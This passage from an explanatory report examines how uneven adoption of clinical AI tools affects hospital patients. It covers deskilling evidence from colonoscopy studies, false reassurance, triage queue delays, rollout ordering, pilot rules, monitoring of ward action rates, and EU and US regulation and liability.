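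## Protecting patients who are treated without the tool

Introducing a tool for some patients could make care worse for the others, though comparisons between wards with and without the tool usually assume that care without it stays the same. Staff may lose skill at working without the tool, or feel falsely reassured on a ward where no software is running. And if software sets the order in which a radiologist reads scans, everyone it doesn't flag has to wait longer.

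Any of these effects would also make the tool look better than it is. Suppose doctors find a growth in 28% of patients before a hospital adopts AI, and afterwards in 30% of those examined with AI and 25% of those examined without it. The two later groups differ by 5 percentage points, but 3 of those points come from worse care for the patients examined without AI.

### The fall in unaided detection in Poland

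Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, cites a survey of US healthcare workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing their skills. The best-known evidence that this happens comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting polyps in late 2021. The centres then used it on some days and not others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years' experience.

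The study compared roughly three months before the launch with three months after it. It left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the launch, while doctors were getting used to the software.

| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Doctor found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | Off | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After the launch | Off | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| After the launch | On | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

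Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex, with an odds ratio of 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). Omer Ahmad of University College London, who was not involved in the study, called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling (quoted in Healthcare in Europe's *Using AI support makes endoscopists lose skills, study finds*).

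However, the detection rate with AI (25.3%) was also lower than the rate before the launch, although that difference could be due to chance. A change in the patients or the period may therefore explain part of the fall. If doctors who had never used AI would also have found adenomas in 25.3% of the later patients, loss of skill would explain only about half of the 6-point fall. Budzyń and colleagues cite a trial in which the same software raised detection by about 20% in relative terms. If it did so here, doctors who had never used it would have found adenomas in only about 21% of the later patients (25.3 ÷ 1.2), and loss of skill would explain none of the fall.

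But a loss of skill could also have lowered both rates. The software can mark only what the camera shows, so a doctor who has become less thorough may find fewer adenomas even when the software is on.

After the launch, the patients were slightly younger (a median of 59 years, down from 62), and more of them were men (45.4%, up from 38.0%). Adenomas are more common in men and in older people, so the change in age would tend to lower the proportion of patients with adenomas, while the change in sex would tend to raise it. In January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists for diagnostic examinations. These patients may have differed from earlier ones in ways the adjustment missed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the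 bowel.

The five female doctors accounted for about two-thirds of the fall in unaided detection. Their rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall unaided rate after the launch would have been 26.4%. Doctors who have an unusually good three months often do less well in the next three, even if nothing else changes. This could explain why the best results fell furthest, but not why the average fell.

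It is also unclear how much the missed adenomas mattered. Doctors found about six advanced adenomas per 100 unaided colonoscopies both before and after the launch, so most of the missed growths were probably less dangerous. But the study was too small to rule out a meaningful change in how often doctors found advanced adenomas.

### Different results in Norway and Japan

A larger trial in Norway found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

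| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After allowing for differences between doctors, Pedersen and colleagues found almost no change in the inexperienced doctors' rates from the first phase to the last (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). The group's unadjusted average was still above its starting level, but the three doctors with the lowest starting rates performed only 56 of the group's 476 colonoscopies in the last phase, which pushed the average up.

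For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). This range is compatible with no loss, but also with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the one in Poland. The trial would also have missed a decline in spotting polyps smaller than 5 mm. The inexperienced doctors' last phase came on average almost two years after their first colonoscopy in the trial, so ordinary practice could have made up for some loss of skill.

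The Norwegian study tested removal of the tool, while the Polish study tested a period of mixed use, and this difference matters most for a hospital with uneven adoption. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear after the tool is gone. If so, the Norwegian result is reassuring for a hospital that stops using its software, but the Polish result is more relevant to a hospital that has it in only half its rooms. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

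A Japanese study also looked at mixed use and found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one hospital that had AI in half its endoscopy rooms from 2021 to 2023. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors took part. The analysis compared 2,356 patients examined with AI with 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI arrived continued to improve in unaided examinations, and the others showed no significant change.

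So mixed use does not always reduce unaided detection. But ordinary learning over three years could have hidden a modest loss, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes that the study team included developers of the software.

The two groups of Japanese patients may not have been fully comparable either. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) point out that doctors found more large adenomas and cancers without AI. They suggest that AI may have distracted doctors with trivial growths, in which case the patients examined without it were better off. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura and colleagues report 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it. They argue that AI was unlikely to affect the detection of such large tumours, which averaged about 2 cm, and that the groups probably differed in ways the matching missed.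 But if the patients examined without AI were more likely to have growths, that could also have hidden a decline in doctors' unaided skill.

None of these studies included complete beginners, who might never learn to work unaided. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pooled five randomised trials and says the priority for future research is how training with AI affects later unaided performance.

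Doctors who have AI on some days and not others still need to use their old skills every week. Some doctors think the worry about lost skills will pass, but their argument holds only where the technology is available. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls fearing that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Over time, better technology let them handle many complications without opening it.

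### When no warning means nothing

On a ward with a risk score, the absence of a warning is useful information. In the earlier false-alarm example, where 2% of patients were going to deteriorate, the score left 886 of 1,000 unflagged. Four of those would deteriorate, a risk of about 0.45%. On a similar ward without the score, nobody has a warning and the average risk is still 2%. A nurse who takes a blank screen to mean the same thing on both wards will underestimate the risk on the ward without the score, where it is more than four times as high.

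None of the trials discussed so far measured how often this happens, or whether staff rotation and poor handovers make it more likely. The closest evidence is a mammography experiment cited by Budzyń and colleagues, in which readers were worse at detecting cancer when they expected AI support. The experiment suggests that expecting a tool's help can make people less careful, but it did not involve staff moving between wards.

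A ward's average results could easily hide the problem. Suppose permanent staff notice 75% of deteriorating patients in time, while nurses visiting from a ward with the score notice 60%. If visiting nurses cover a fifth of the shifts, the ward's average falls only to 72%. A hospital could instead check how often visiting nurses complete scheduled observations on the ward without the score, before and after their home ward gets it. It could compare them with nurses who work only on wards without the score, in case something else changed at the same time.

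Transfers between wards create a similar risk, and they were common enough in the CONCERN trial to disrupt its planned analysis. A patient's score from the previous ward soon goes out of date. CONCERN forecasts 24 hours ahead, so a green score from Monday morning is no reason for reassurance on Tuesday afternoon.

### Longer waits for unflagged scans

Triage software checks scans for signs of an urgent condition and moves suspicious ones to the front of the radiologist's list. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared more than 87 such products. The radiologist still has the same number of scans to read, so reading one patient's scan sooner can delay another's.

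Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, FDA researchers, model this trade-off with queueing theory. Suppose one radiologist finishes each scan before starting the next, and flagged and unflagged scans take equally long on average. Their equations then simplify to:

**Average wait if flagged** = ρS ÷ (1 − ρf)

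**Average wait if not flagged** = ρS ÷ [(1 − ρf) × (1 − ρ)]

Here ρ is the share of the radiologist's time taken up by incoming scans, S is the average reading time and f is the share of scans the software flags. With a reading time of 30 minutes and 10% of scans flagged, the waits are:

| Radiologist's time taken up | Everyone, without AI | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 minutes | 16 minutes | 32 minutes |
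| 80% | 120 minutes | 26 minutes | 130 minutes |
| 90% | 270 minutes | 30 minutes | 297 minutes |

The average wait across all patients doesn't change. In the table's middle row, one patient in ten waits 94 minutes less, and the other nine each wait about ten minutes more. *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023) found that triage software saves the most time in busy, short-staffed departments. The table shows that unflagged patients also lose the most time in those departments.

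A ten-minute delay may be justified if the software finds a stroke an hour and a half sooner, but it is harder to justify if the software raises many false alarms. With 30% of scans flagged instead of 10%, the unflagged patients in the middle row would wait 158 minutes. Mastrianni and colleagues simulated a hospital with software to flag a blocked artery in the brain but no software to flag subdural haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain. At the setting that saved the most time for patients with a blockage, those with bleeding waited up to about 15 minutes longer than without AI. With many more false alarms, their delay grew to about 50 minutes.

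Patients whose disease the software misses also wait behind those it flags. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020) warn in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* that reports can take "dangerously long" when software wrongly clears an X-ray and sends it to the end of the list.

Uneven adoption adds another group of unflagged patients. If the software checks only emergency scans but the same radiologist also reads ward scans, the software can never flag a ward patient with a brain haemorrhage. In the middle row of the table, that patient would wait 130 minutes on average, while an identical patient flagged in the emergency department would wait 26 minutes.

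Measurements from real departments are incomplete. The review *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* cites one deployment that cut the median time to detect bleeding in the brain from 512 minutes to 19, but this figure does not measure what happened to other patients.

*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) does give results for normal scans. At a Singapore hospital, eight radiologists reported 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival, then reported them again after a four-week break in an order set by AI. The median time from the start of a reporting session to a finished report fell from 563 to 19 minutes for critical X-rays, and from 672 to 64 minutes for normal ones.

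But the radiologists also had a new report-writing tool, which cut the median time spent on a normal X-ray from two minutes to 12 seconds. The study can't separate the tool's effect from that of the new order. With AI, the median for normal X-rays was about eight minutes longer than the median for all X-rays, so reordering may have delayed them slightly. Sridharan and colleagues warn that normal and non-urgent scans could wait longer in departments with fewer radiologists.

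Neither source isolates how much reordering delays unflagged scans in ordinary work. A hospital can measure this delay by comparing the time from scan to report before and after the launch, separately for flagged scans, unflagged scans and scans the software never checks.

### Practical protections

None of these protections has strong evidence behind it, but several cost little.

| Protection | Risk it addresses | Evidence |
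|---|---|---|
| A visible sign that no tool is running | False reassurance | Untested |
| The same minimum schedule of checks on every ward | False reassurance | Untested for this purpose |
| Handover of recent scores | Lost or outdated warnings | Untested |
| Regular unaided practice with feedback | Loss of skill | Untested; studies of mixed use conflict |
| Measures to stop unflagged scans waiting too long | Delays in the queue | Simulation only |

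A visible sign, such as "No risk score on this ward", should appear where staff would normally look for the score. Individual patients the tool doesn't cover need a sign too. Staff may stop noticing a permanent message, so a manager could occasionally ask them during a shift which of their patients have a score.

*Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, recommends periodic "AI-off" practice. But the Polish doctors were already working without AI in 47% of the colonoscopies counted after the launch. If AI caused the fall in detection there, regular unaided work was not enough to prevent it. Feedback on what doctors missed might make the practice more useful, but the colonoscopy studies did not test this.

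A hospital also needs enough cases to tell whether unaided skill is falling. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop like the one in Poland, from 28.4% to 22.4%, it would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each period. With 100 in each, a doctor's rate could easily change by 12 points by chance. The hospital should therefore combine results from many doctors before concluding that AI has affected their skill, and not judge individuals on a few months of data.

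**A handover** should include the latest score, when the software produced it, whether it was rising and what staff had done about it. In the opening example, the first team could pass on the yellow score and the extra checks it prompted, and point out that the new ward cannot update the score. The new team could then continue the extra checks until a clinician has reassessed the patient. If her last score was green, the first team should warn that it will soon be out of date, so that the new team doesn't rely on it to reduce checks.

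## Choosing the order of rollout and checking that care stays equal

Few hospitals can connect, train and support every ward on the same day, so some patients usually wait for a new tool. The order of the rollout determines who benefits first and who encounters the tool's early faults. It also affects whether the hospital can tell if the tool works.

### Four ways to order a rollout

| Order | Fairness | Safety | What the hospital can learn |
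|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers first | Favours patients whose clinicians are keen on the tool | Keen users report faults, but may forgive them too | Little about how reluctant staff will use it |
| Readiest units first | Favours units that already have good equipment and support | Fewest technical failures | Whether the tool works in good conditions |
| Neediest units first | Favours patients with the most to gain | A faulty tool reaches the sickest patients first | Little, because units chosen after a bad spell often improve anyway |
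| Random order | Gives every unit the same chance of going early | The hospital can stop between steps | The most, if the analysis allows for changes over time |

Volunteers are the easiest to start with, but their results may not carry over to other staff. For example, residents who didn't ask for an AI scribe might save less time than the few who opted in.

**Starting with the units that are most ready** avoids predictable technical failures, but a ward without compatible software or a project manager may wait years for its turn. A hospital that chooses this order should set a date and a budget for getting the remaining wards ready.

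**Starting with the neediest units** does the most good if the tool works. Alerts are also more often right in units where more patients deteriorate. But need is easy to measure badly. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used algorithm that underestimated how ill Black patients were, so the number who qualified for extra care was less than half what it should have been. A hospital that ranked its units by a flawed measure of need could repeat the mistake on a smaller scale.

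Giving the tool first to the wards with the worst recent results also makes it look better than it is. Suppose ten identical wards each expect ten deaths a quarter. By chance alone, the worst of them will typically have about 15. If the hospital gives that ward the tool, deaths there will probably fall back to about ten the next quarter, a drop of a third, even if the tool does nothing.

**Random order** avoids this problem. In a stepped-wedge design, every ward starts without the tool, and groups of wards then switch to it on randomly assigned dates until all have it. The trial of septic shock warnings in four children's emergency departments used this design.

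The analysis has to compare wards during the same period. Suppose 12 wards switch in four groups of three, one group every three months after an initial three months without the tool. Over the same 15 months, the death rate falls steadily from 2% to 1% for unrelated reasons, and the tool is useless:

| Period | Wards without the tool | Wards with the tool | Death rate on all wards |
|---|---|---|---|
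| 1 | 12 | 0 | 2.00% |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 1.75% |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 1.50% |
| 4 | 3 | 9 | 1.25% |
| 5 | 0 | 12 | 1.00% |

If the wards are the same size, the average death rate is 1.75% without the tool and 1.25% with it. Comparing these averages would make a useless tool appear to prevent more than a quarter of deaths. Comparing wards within each period correctly shows no difference. The last period adds little to this comparison because no ward is still without the tool.

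A hospital can combine these approaches. It could require every ward to pass a technical check, place the wards with the greatest need in the first half of the rollout, and draw lots to set the order within each half. Comparisons between early and late wards would be harder to interpret because the two groups will differ, but the sickest patients would get earlier access, and comparisons within each half would still be fair.

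### Whether it is fair to make patients wait

The argument against waiting is strongest when a tool has already worked elsewhere. A six-month delay on wards with 5,000 eligible encounters a year could mean eight or nine additional deaths, according to the estimate based on the CONCERN trial. The patients on those wards did not agree to wait. A lottery gives them an equal chance of getting the tool early, but those whose ward comes last still bear the risk of the delay.

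Nobody knows whether the tool will help in this hospital until somebody has tested it there. The model for detecting blocked kidneys failed its first silent trial, and kidney alerts were followed by more deaths in some hospitals. Research ethicists use the term equipoise for genuine uncertainty among experts about which of two options is better. While that uncertainty lasts, the hospital is not knowingly giving worse care to the patients who wait.

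Releasing a faulty tool on every ward at once harms patients throughout the hospital and leaves no wards without the tool for comparison. Vanderbilt gave its AI scribe to all eligible clinicians on one day, so it did not have to choose who would wait. But a hospital that released a sepsis score this way could compare its results only with those from before the release.

The value of a pilot depends on how likely the tool is to be harmful. Suppose that, across all of a hospital's wards, a tool will either prevent 17 deaths a year or cause ten, and that there is a 30% chance it is harmful. If the hospital releases it everywhere and never learns which is true, it can expect to prevent 0.7 × 17 − 0.3 × 10, or 8.9 deaths a year. If it tests the tool on half its wards for six months and then makes the right decision, it can expect to prevent 8.2 deaths in the first year and 11.9 in each later year.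 With the pilot, the hospital can therefore expect to prevent 0.7 fewer deaths in the first year but three more in each year after that.

If the chance of harm is only 5%, the same pilot leads to 3.7 more deaths in the first year and prevents only 0.5 a year afterwards, so it takes more than seven years to make up for the delay. Good evidence from similar hospitals that harm is unlikely therefore weakens the case for a long pilot.

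The calculation also assumes that a six-month pilot gives the right answer, but the pilot would have too few encounters to rely on deaths alone. To have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction in deaths as large as CONCERN's, a hospital would need about 10,600 encounters in each group, before allowing for similarities between patients on the same ward. In this example, it would have 1,250. A pilot has to rely on measures that change sooner, such as how quickly staff reach patients who are getting worse.

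Much of the disagreement disappears if the hospital can train only three wards a quarter. The same number of patients will wait whatever the order, so drawing lots does not make patients worse off overall, although ignoring large differences in need may still be wrong. Holding back a tool that the hospital could introduce immediately is harder to defend, and requires real doubt about whether the tool works.

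### Rules to set before the pilot begins

A pilot without an end date tends to become permanent. The people who run it have usually argued for the tool, and a mixed result is easy to read as a reason to carry on. Writing the rules first makes this harder. The following example is for a deterioration score on two wards, with two similar wards for comparison:

| Decision | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
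| Length | Six months, plus a single three-month extension if staff have seen fewer than 100 alerts |
| Extend to more wards | Staff reach deteriorating patients at least 30 minutes sooner than on the comparison wards, and complete as many scheduled checks on patients with a green score |
| Pause at once | A score appears under the wrong patient's name, or the developer changes the model before the hospital has tested the new version |
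| Withdraw | More patients deteriorate unnoticed than on the comparison wards, or the pilot ends without meeting the conditions for extension |

These thresholds are illustrations, and no trial has established the right ones. The second condition for extension matters because a tool could speed up care for the patients it flags while staff neglect those it doesn't flag.

The length of a pilot should depend on how many relevant cases it will produce. If the two wards treat 1,000 patients in six months and 2% deteriorate, the hospital will have only 20 cases to estimate the score's sensitivity from. A measured sensitivity of 80% would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take 62 deteriorating patients, or about 3,100 patients overall. A silent period can supply these cases more quickly because the software can run on every ward without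 affecting care. The hospital can then use the pilot mainly to study how staff respond.

Testing the results repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If a tool has no effect, a single test for a difference at the usual 5% threshold carries a 5% chance of a false alarm. With five evenly spaced tests of the accumulating data, the chance rises to about 14%, and with ten, to about 19%. One common solution is to require a much larger difference in the early tests, around three standard errors, and apply roughly the usual threshold only at the end.

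The hospital can stop using a tool on weaker evidence than it would need to expand it. Continuing with a harmful tool and delaying a useful one both do harm, but a pause is usually easy to reverse. A single score under the wrong patient's name is enough reason to switch the software off while someone finds the cause.

Switching the tool off is also risky, because staff may have come to depend on it. The withdrawal plan should include restoring any checks that staff had reduced, telling each shift that the scores are no longer available, and naming the person who can decide at night to switch the tool off.

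### Monitoring wards, clinicians and patient groups

Monitoring has to continue after the pilot ends. AHRQ warns that clinicians may become less vigilant over time if an AI model rarely makes errors, so good results in the first six months do not guarantee good results in the third year. According to the American Hospital Association article *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap*, 79% of US hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024 monitored it after introducing it, and 74% evaluated it for bias. Those figures do not show whether the hospitals compared their own wards.

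The association recommends dividing the work among the staff who use a tool, a risk team that monitors its performance and bias, and internal auditors who verify the results. This also makes sense when adoption is uneven, since a ward manager sees only one ward and is unlikely to notice that patients in the next ward get different care.

The hospital should track coverage, the action rate and patient outcomes for each ward, including outcomes for patients who had no alert. Incident reports are a poor substitute. In *MDEF-AI*, a conceptual paper on evaluating decision support, Karraz and Shahin (2026) argue that such reports hide the harm from false reassurance because they contain no sign that AI was involved.

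They also argue that making clinicians commit to an answer first cannot help when the tool makes no recommendation, because nothing triggers the step. This claim is too strong for tools that read images, since a radiologist can record an opinion on every scan before learning whether the software marked anything. The argument is more convincing for a score that runs all day in the background. Starting from patients who deteriorated, as in the search for harmful overrides, would also uncover cases where the tool made no recommendation.

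Individual clinicians usually handle too few alerts to be ranked. Suppose ten nurses each receive four alerts in a month and each nurse has a 50% chance of acting on each alert. The chance that at least one nurse will act on none is 48%, so a manager who confronted that nurse may well be reacting to chance. Combining several months of data and sharing the results privately is safer.

The order of the rollout can create a gap in coverage between patient groups even if every clinician treats patients alike. Suppose a score covers 90% of patients on wards that have had the full rollout and 10% elsewhere, and that language makes no difference to coverage on any ward. If 75% of English-speaking patients are on the fully covered wards but only half of the other patients are, coverage is 70% for English speakers and 50% for the rest. Changing which ward comes next might close this gap, but training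 staff in fair treatment would not.

### A ward that acts on fewer alerts

Suppose staff on one ward acted on 12 of their 40 alerts last month, or 30%, while the hospital's average was 50%. If the ward's true rate were also 50%, the standard error would be:

**Standard error** = √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 40) = 0.079, or 7.9 percentage points

The 20-point gap is therefore about 2.5 standard errors. A ward with a true rate of 50% would be at least 20 points above or below the average in about 1.7% of months.

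This is a good reason to look more closely, but not proof that the ward is different. In a hospital with 20 such wards, there is a 28% chance that at least one will show a gap this large in any given month, even if all of them behave identically. The calculation also treats the 40 alerts as independent. If they came from ten patients with four alerts each, and the responses to one patient's alerts were moderately similar (a correlation of 0.3), the standard error would rise to 10.9 points and the gap would be only 1.8 standard errors.

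Even a real difference doesn't show whether the ward is doing badly. Suppose ten of the 40 alerts were correct and needed a response. Both of these teams have an action rate of 30%:

| | Correct alerts acted on | False alerts acted on | Correct alerts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 9 of 10 | 3 of 30 | 1 |
| Team B | 3 of 10 | 9 of 30 | 7 |

Team A is choosing very well which alerts to act on. If managers told it to match the hospital's average, it would have to act on eight more alerts, at most one of which could be correct. Team B has a serious problem, but a target would not fix it. If Team B acted on eight more alerts at random, it would reach only two more of the seven patients it had missed.

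A target for the action rate can also make the rate unreliable, because staff under pressure to raise it can click "accept" and carry on as before. Physicians in Seoul did something similar when they withdrew orders after an alert and then placed them again. The hospital could then no longer use the rate as a warning sign, and patients would not benefit.

To tell the two teams apart, reviewers should read all 40 alerts and judge them in the same way as overrides, which takes ten hours at 15 minutes per alert. They should also ask the staff, who may know that the alerts arrive after the morning round has dealt with the problem, or that nobody is sure who should answer them at night. The hospital may need to change the threshold if the ward's patients differ from those elsewhere, or add a nurse if there is a staffing problem.

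### European rules on oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act explicitly names automation bias, which is unusual among laws on medical software. It requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system's output, interpret that output correctly, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to monitor how the system operates.

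Awareness of automation bias offers modest protection. Even the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan scored much lower when the advice contained errors. A hospital could satisfy the wording of Article 14 and still have staff who follow wrong advice, so it should test whether they do.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sets their start date as 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices, and 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so a hospital with such a tool should ask its supplier which date applies.

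A tool on the market before its compliance date falls under these rules only if its design later changes significantly. In 2029, a hospital could therefore be using an older sepsis score that isn't subject to Article 14 alongside a new one that is. Developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, which may matter to publicly run hospitals.

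MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) explains that the medical device trade body sought to have the AI requirements applied only through the existing device regulations, but medical technology stayed within the Act's high-risk rules. In December 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) also put forward changes to the device regulations and to the AI Act's list of product laws. Hospitals should check the dates again before planning around them.

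Two other parts of the July amendments matter sooner for hospitals. The Act previously required organisations to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, and now requires them to take measures to support its development. The amendments also extend a legal basis for using sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to organisations that use high-risk AI. They can use such data only in exceptional cases, where it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and with strict safeguards. This could help a hospital check whether a tool works equally well for different ethnic groups.

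### US rules on discrimination, disclosure and devices

The most relevant US rule is section 92.210 of Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Under *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (eCFR, 2024), hospitals that receive federal funding must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of "patient care decision support tools". The definition covers any tool that supports clinical decisions, automated or not, so it includes both paper scoring charts and LLMs.

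Since May 2025, hospitals have also had an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of these characteristics as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool. The duty is broad because many risk scores include the patient's age.

The rule is still in force. In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the wider regulation that concerned gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the affected provisions, which do not include section 92.210, and confirms that the others remain in effect.

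However, enforcement may become narrower. In July 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ended liability under a separate civil rights law, Title VI, for policies that affect racial or national-origin groups unequally without intent to discriminate. Its civil rights office will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination. The change did not rewrite section 92.210, and how much it will affect cases under that section is unclear.

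Hospitals will also have less information from developers. Under the rule on decision support tools, regulators expected hospitals to learn from developers' disclosures whether a tool used characteristics such as race or age, according to DLA Piper (2024), a law firm. Since January 2025, developers of certified records software have had to disclose 31 facts about each predictive tool, including its training data, validation and known limits. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule from the federal office for health information technology, changes certification requirements. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary, the new rule removes the disclosure requirement from 28 December 2026, along with developers' duty to manage the tools' risks.

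The office reasoned that clinicians rarely opened these descriptions during care and that the burden on developers discouraged investment. Many commenters on the proposal objected, and some pointed out that the real readers were hospitals' governance, purchasing and safety teams. Their objection is strong because a committee choosing which wards should get a tool needs to know which patients its developer tested it on. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to demand the 31 facts in their contracts and again with each model update. Hospitals must still look for discrimination, but they will have to obtain the evidence themselves.

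The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Under US law, decision-support software for professionals is exempt if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information such as patient records or guidelines, and it must support a professional's decision. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its advice, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

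The FDA's 2022 guidance on these conditions cited automation bias as a reason to regulate software that gives one specific answer or supports urgent decisions. The agency revised the guidance in January 2026 and now generally intends not to enforce device requirements for software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. More of these tools could therefore reach wards without FDA review, leaving more of the testing to hospitals. *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency published a discussion paper in August on the "unique risks" and potential of generative AI in patient care, so its approach to LLM advisers may change again.

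In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. It recommends formal governance, protection of patients' privacy and data, ongoing quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. When published, the guidance was voluntary and not a condition of accreditation.

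None of these rules expressly requires a hospital to give its wards equal access to a tool, or even to measure differences in access. Article 14 covers how people oversee a system they already have. The FDA's guidance covers what the software does, and the Joint Commission's main recommendations on bias do not set a standard for comparing wards. Conteh and colleagues identify gaps in equity protection and monitoring after launch as two of the four main weaknesses in US regulation of hospital AI.

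Section 92.210, which prohibits discrimination through the *use* of a tool, comes closest to covering uneven rollout. If a hospital gave a useful tool to every adult ward except elderly care, a patient might argue that it had discriminated by age. The hospital could reply that it had not used the tool on that ward and was waiting for evidence in older patients. Its coverage audit's list of excluded groups, with a reason and review date for each, would help it answer such a complaint.

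### Liability for following or ignoring advice

A US malpractice case usually depends on whether the physician gave the care that a reasonable physician would have. Jurors may consider AI advice when applying this standard, but the advice does not replace it. Few cases have tested how jurors do this, so the best evidence comes from experiments in which members of the public judge invented cases.

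*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) asked 2,000 US adults to assess a physician whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the physician had accepted or rejected its advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged physicians who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. Physicians gained no similar protection by rejecting non-standard advice and giving standard care.

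The results suggest that jurors may accept a physician's decision to follow unusual AI advice, as well as a decision to keep to standard care. This differs from a common legal view that physicians are safest if they keep to standard care whatever the AI recommends.

In radiology, ignoring a correct warning looks particularly risky legally. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) described to participants a radiologist who missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. For the bleed, about 73% of participants sided with the patient if the AI had found it, and 50% did if the AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were 79% and 64%.

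Uneven adoption could therefore expose colleagues to different legal risks for the same mistake. In the brain-bleed case, about 56% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had no AI, compared with about 73% when the radiologist had overruled a correct AI finding. A radiologist who knows this may order extra scans whenever the software marks something, even if most of its marks are false. Fear of liability would then push staff to rely too much on the software, even though the hospital trains them to think for themselves.

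These percentages do not predict verdicts, because the participants read short descriptions and answered alone, while real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and argue with each other. The experiments were also about individual physicians, so they provide no direct evidence about whether a jury would blame a hospital for leaving a ward without a tool.

A hospital can still reduce the pressure on its staff. Bernstein and colleagues found that participants could be more lenient towards the radiologist when they learned how often the AI was wrong, which gives hospitals another reason to measure error rates on their own patients. When clinicians reject important advice, they should be able to record a brief reason, such as "known heart failure, already treated". The note helps reviewers judge the decision later and gives the clinician a better defence than closing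 the alert without comment.
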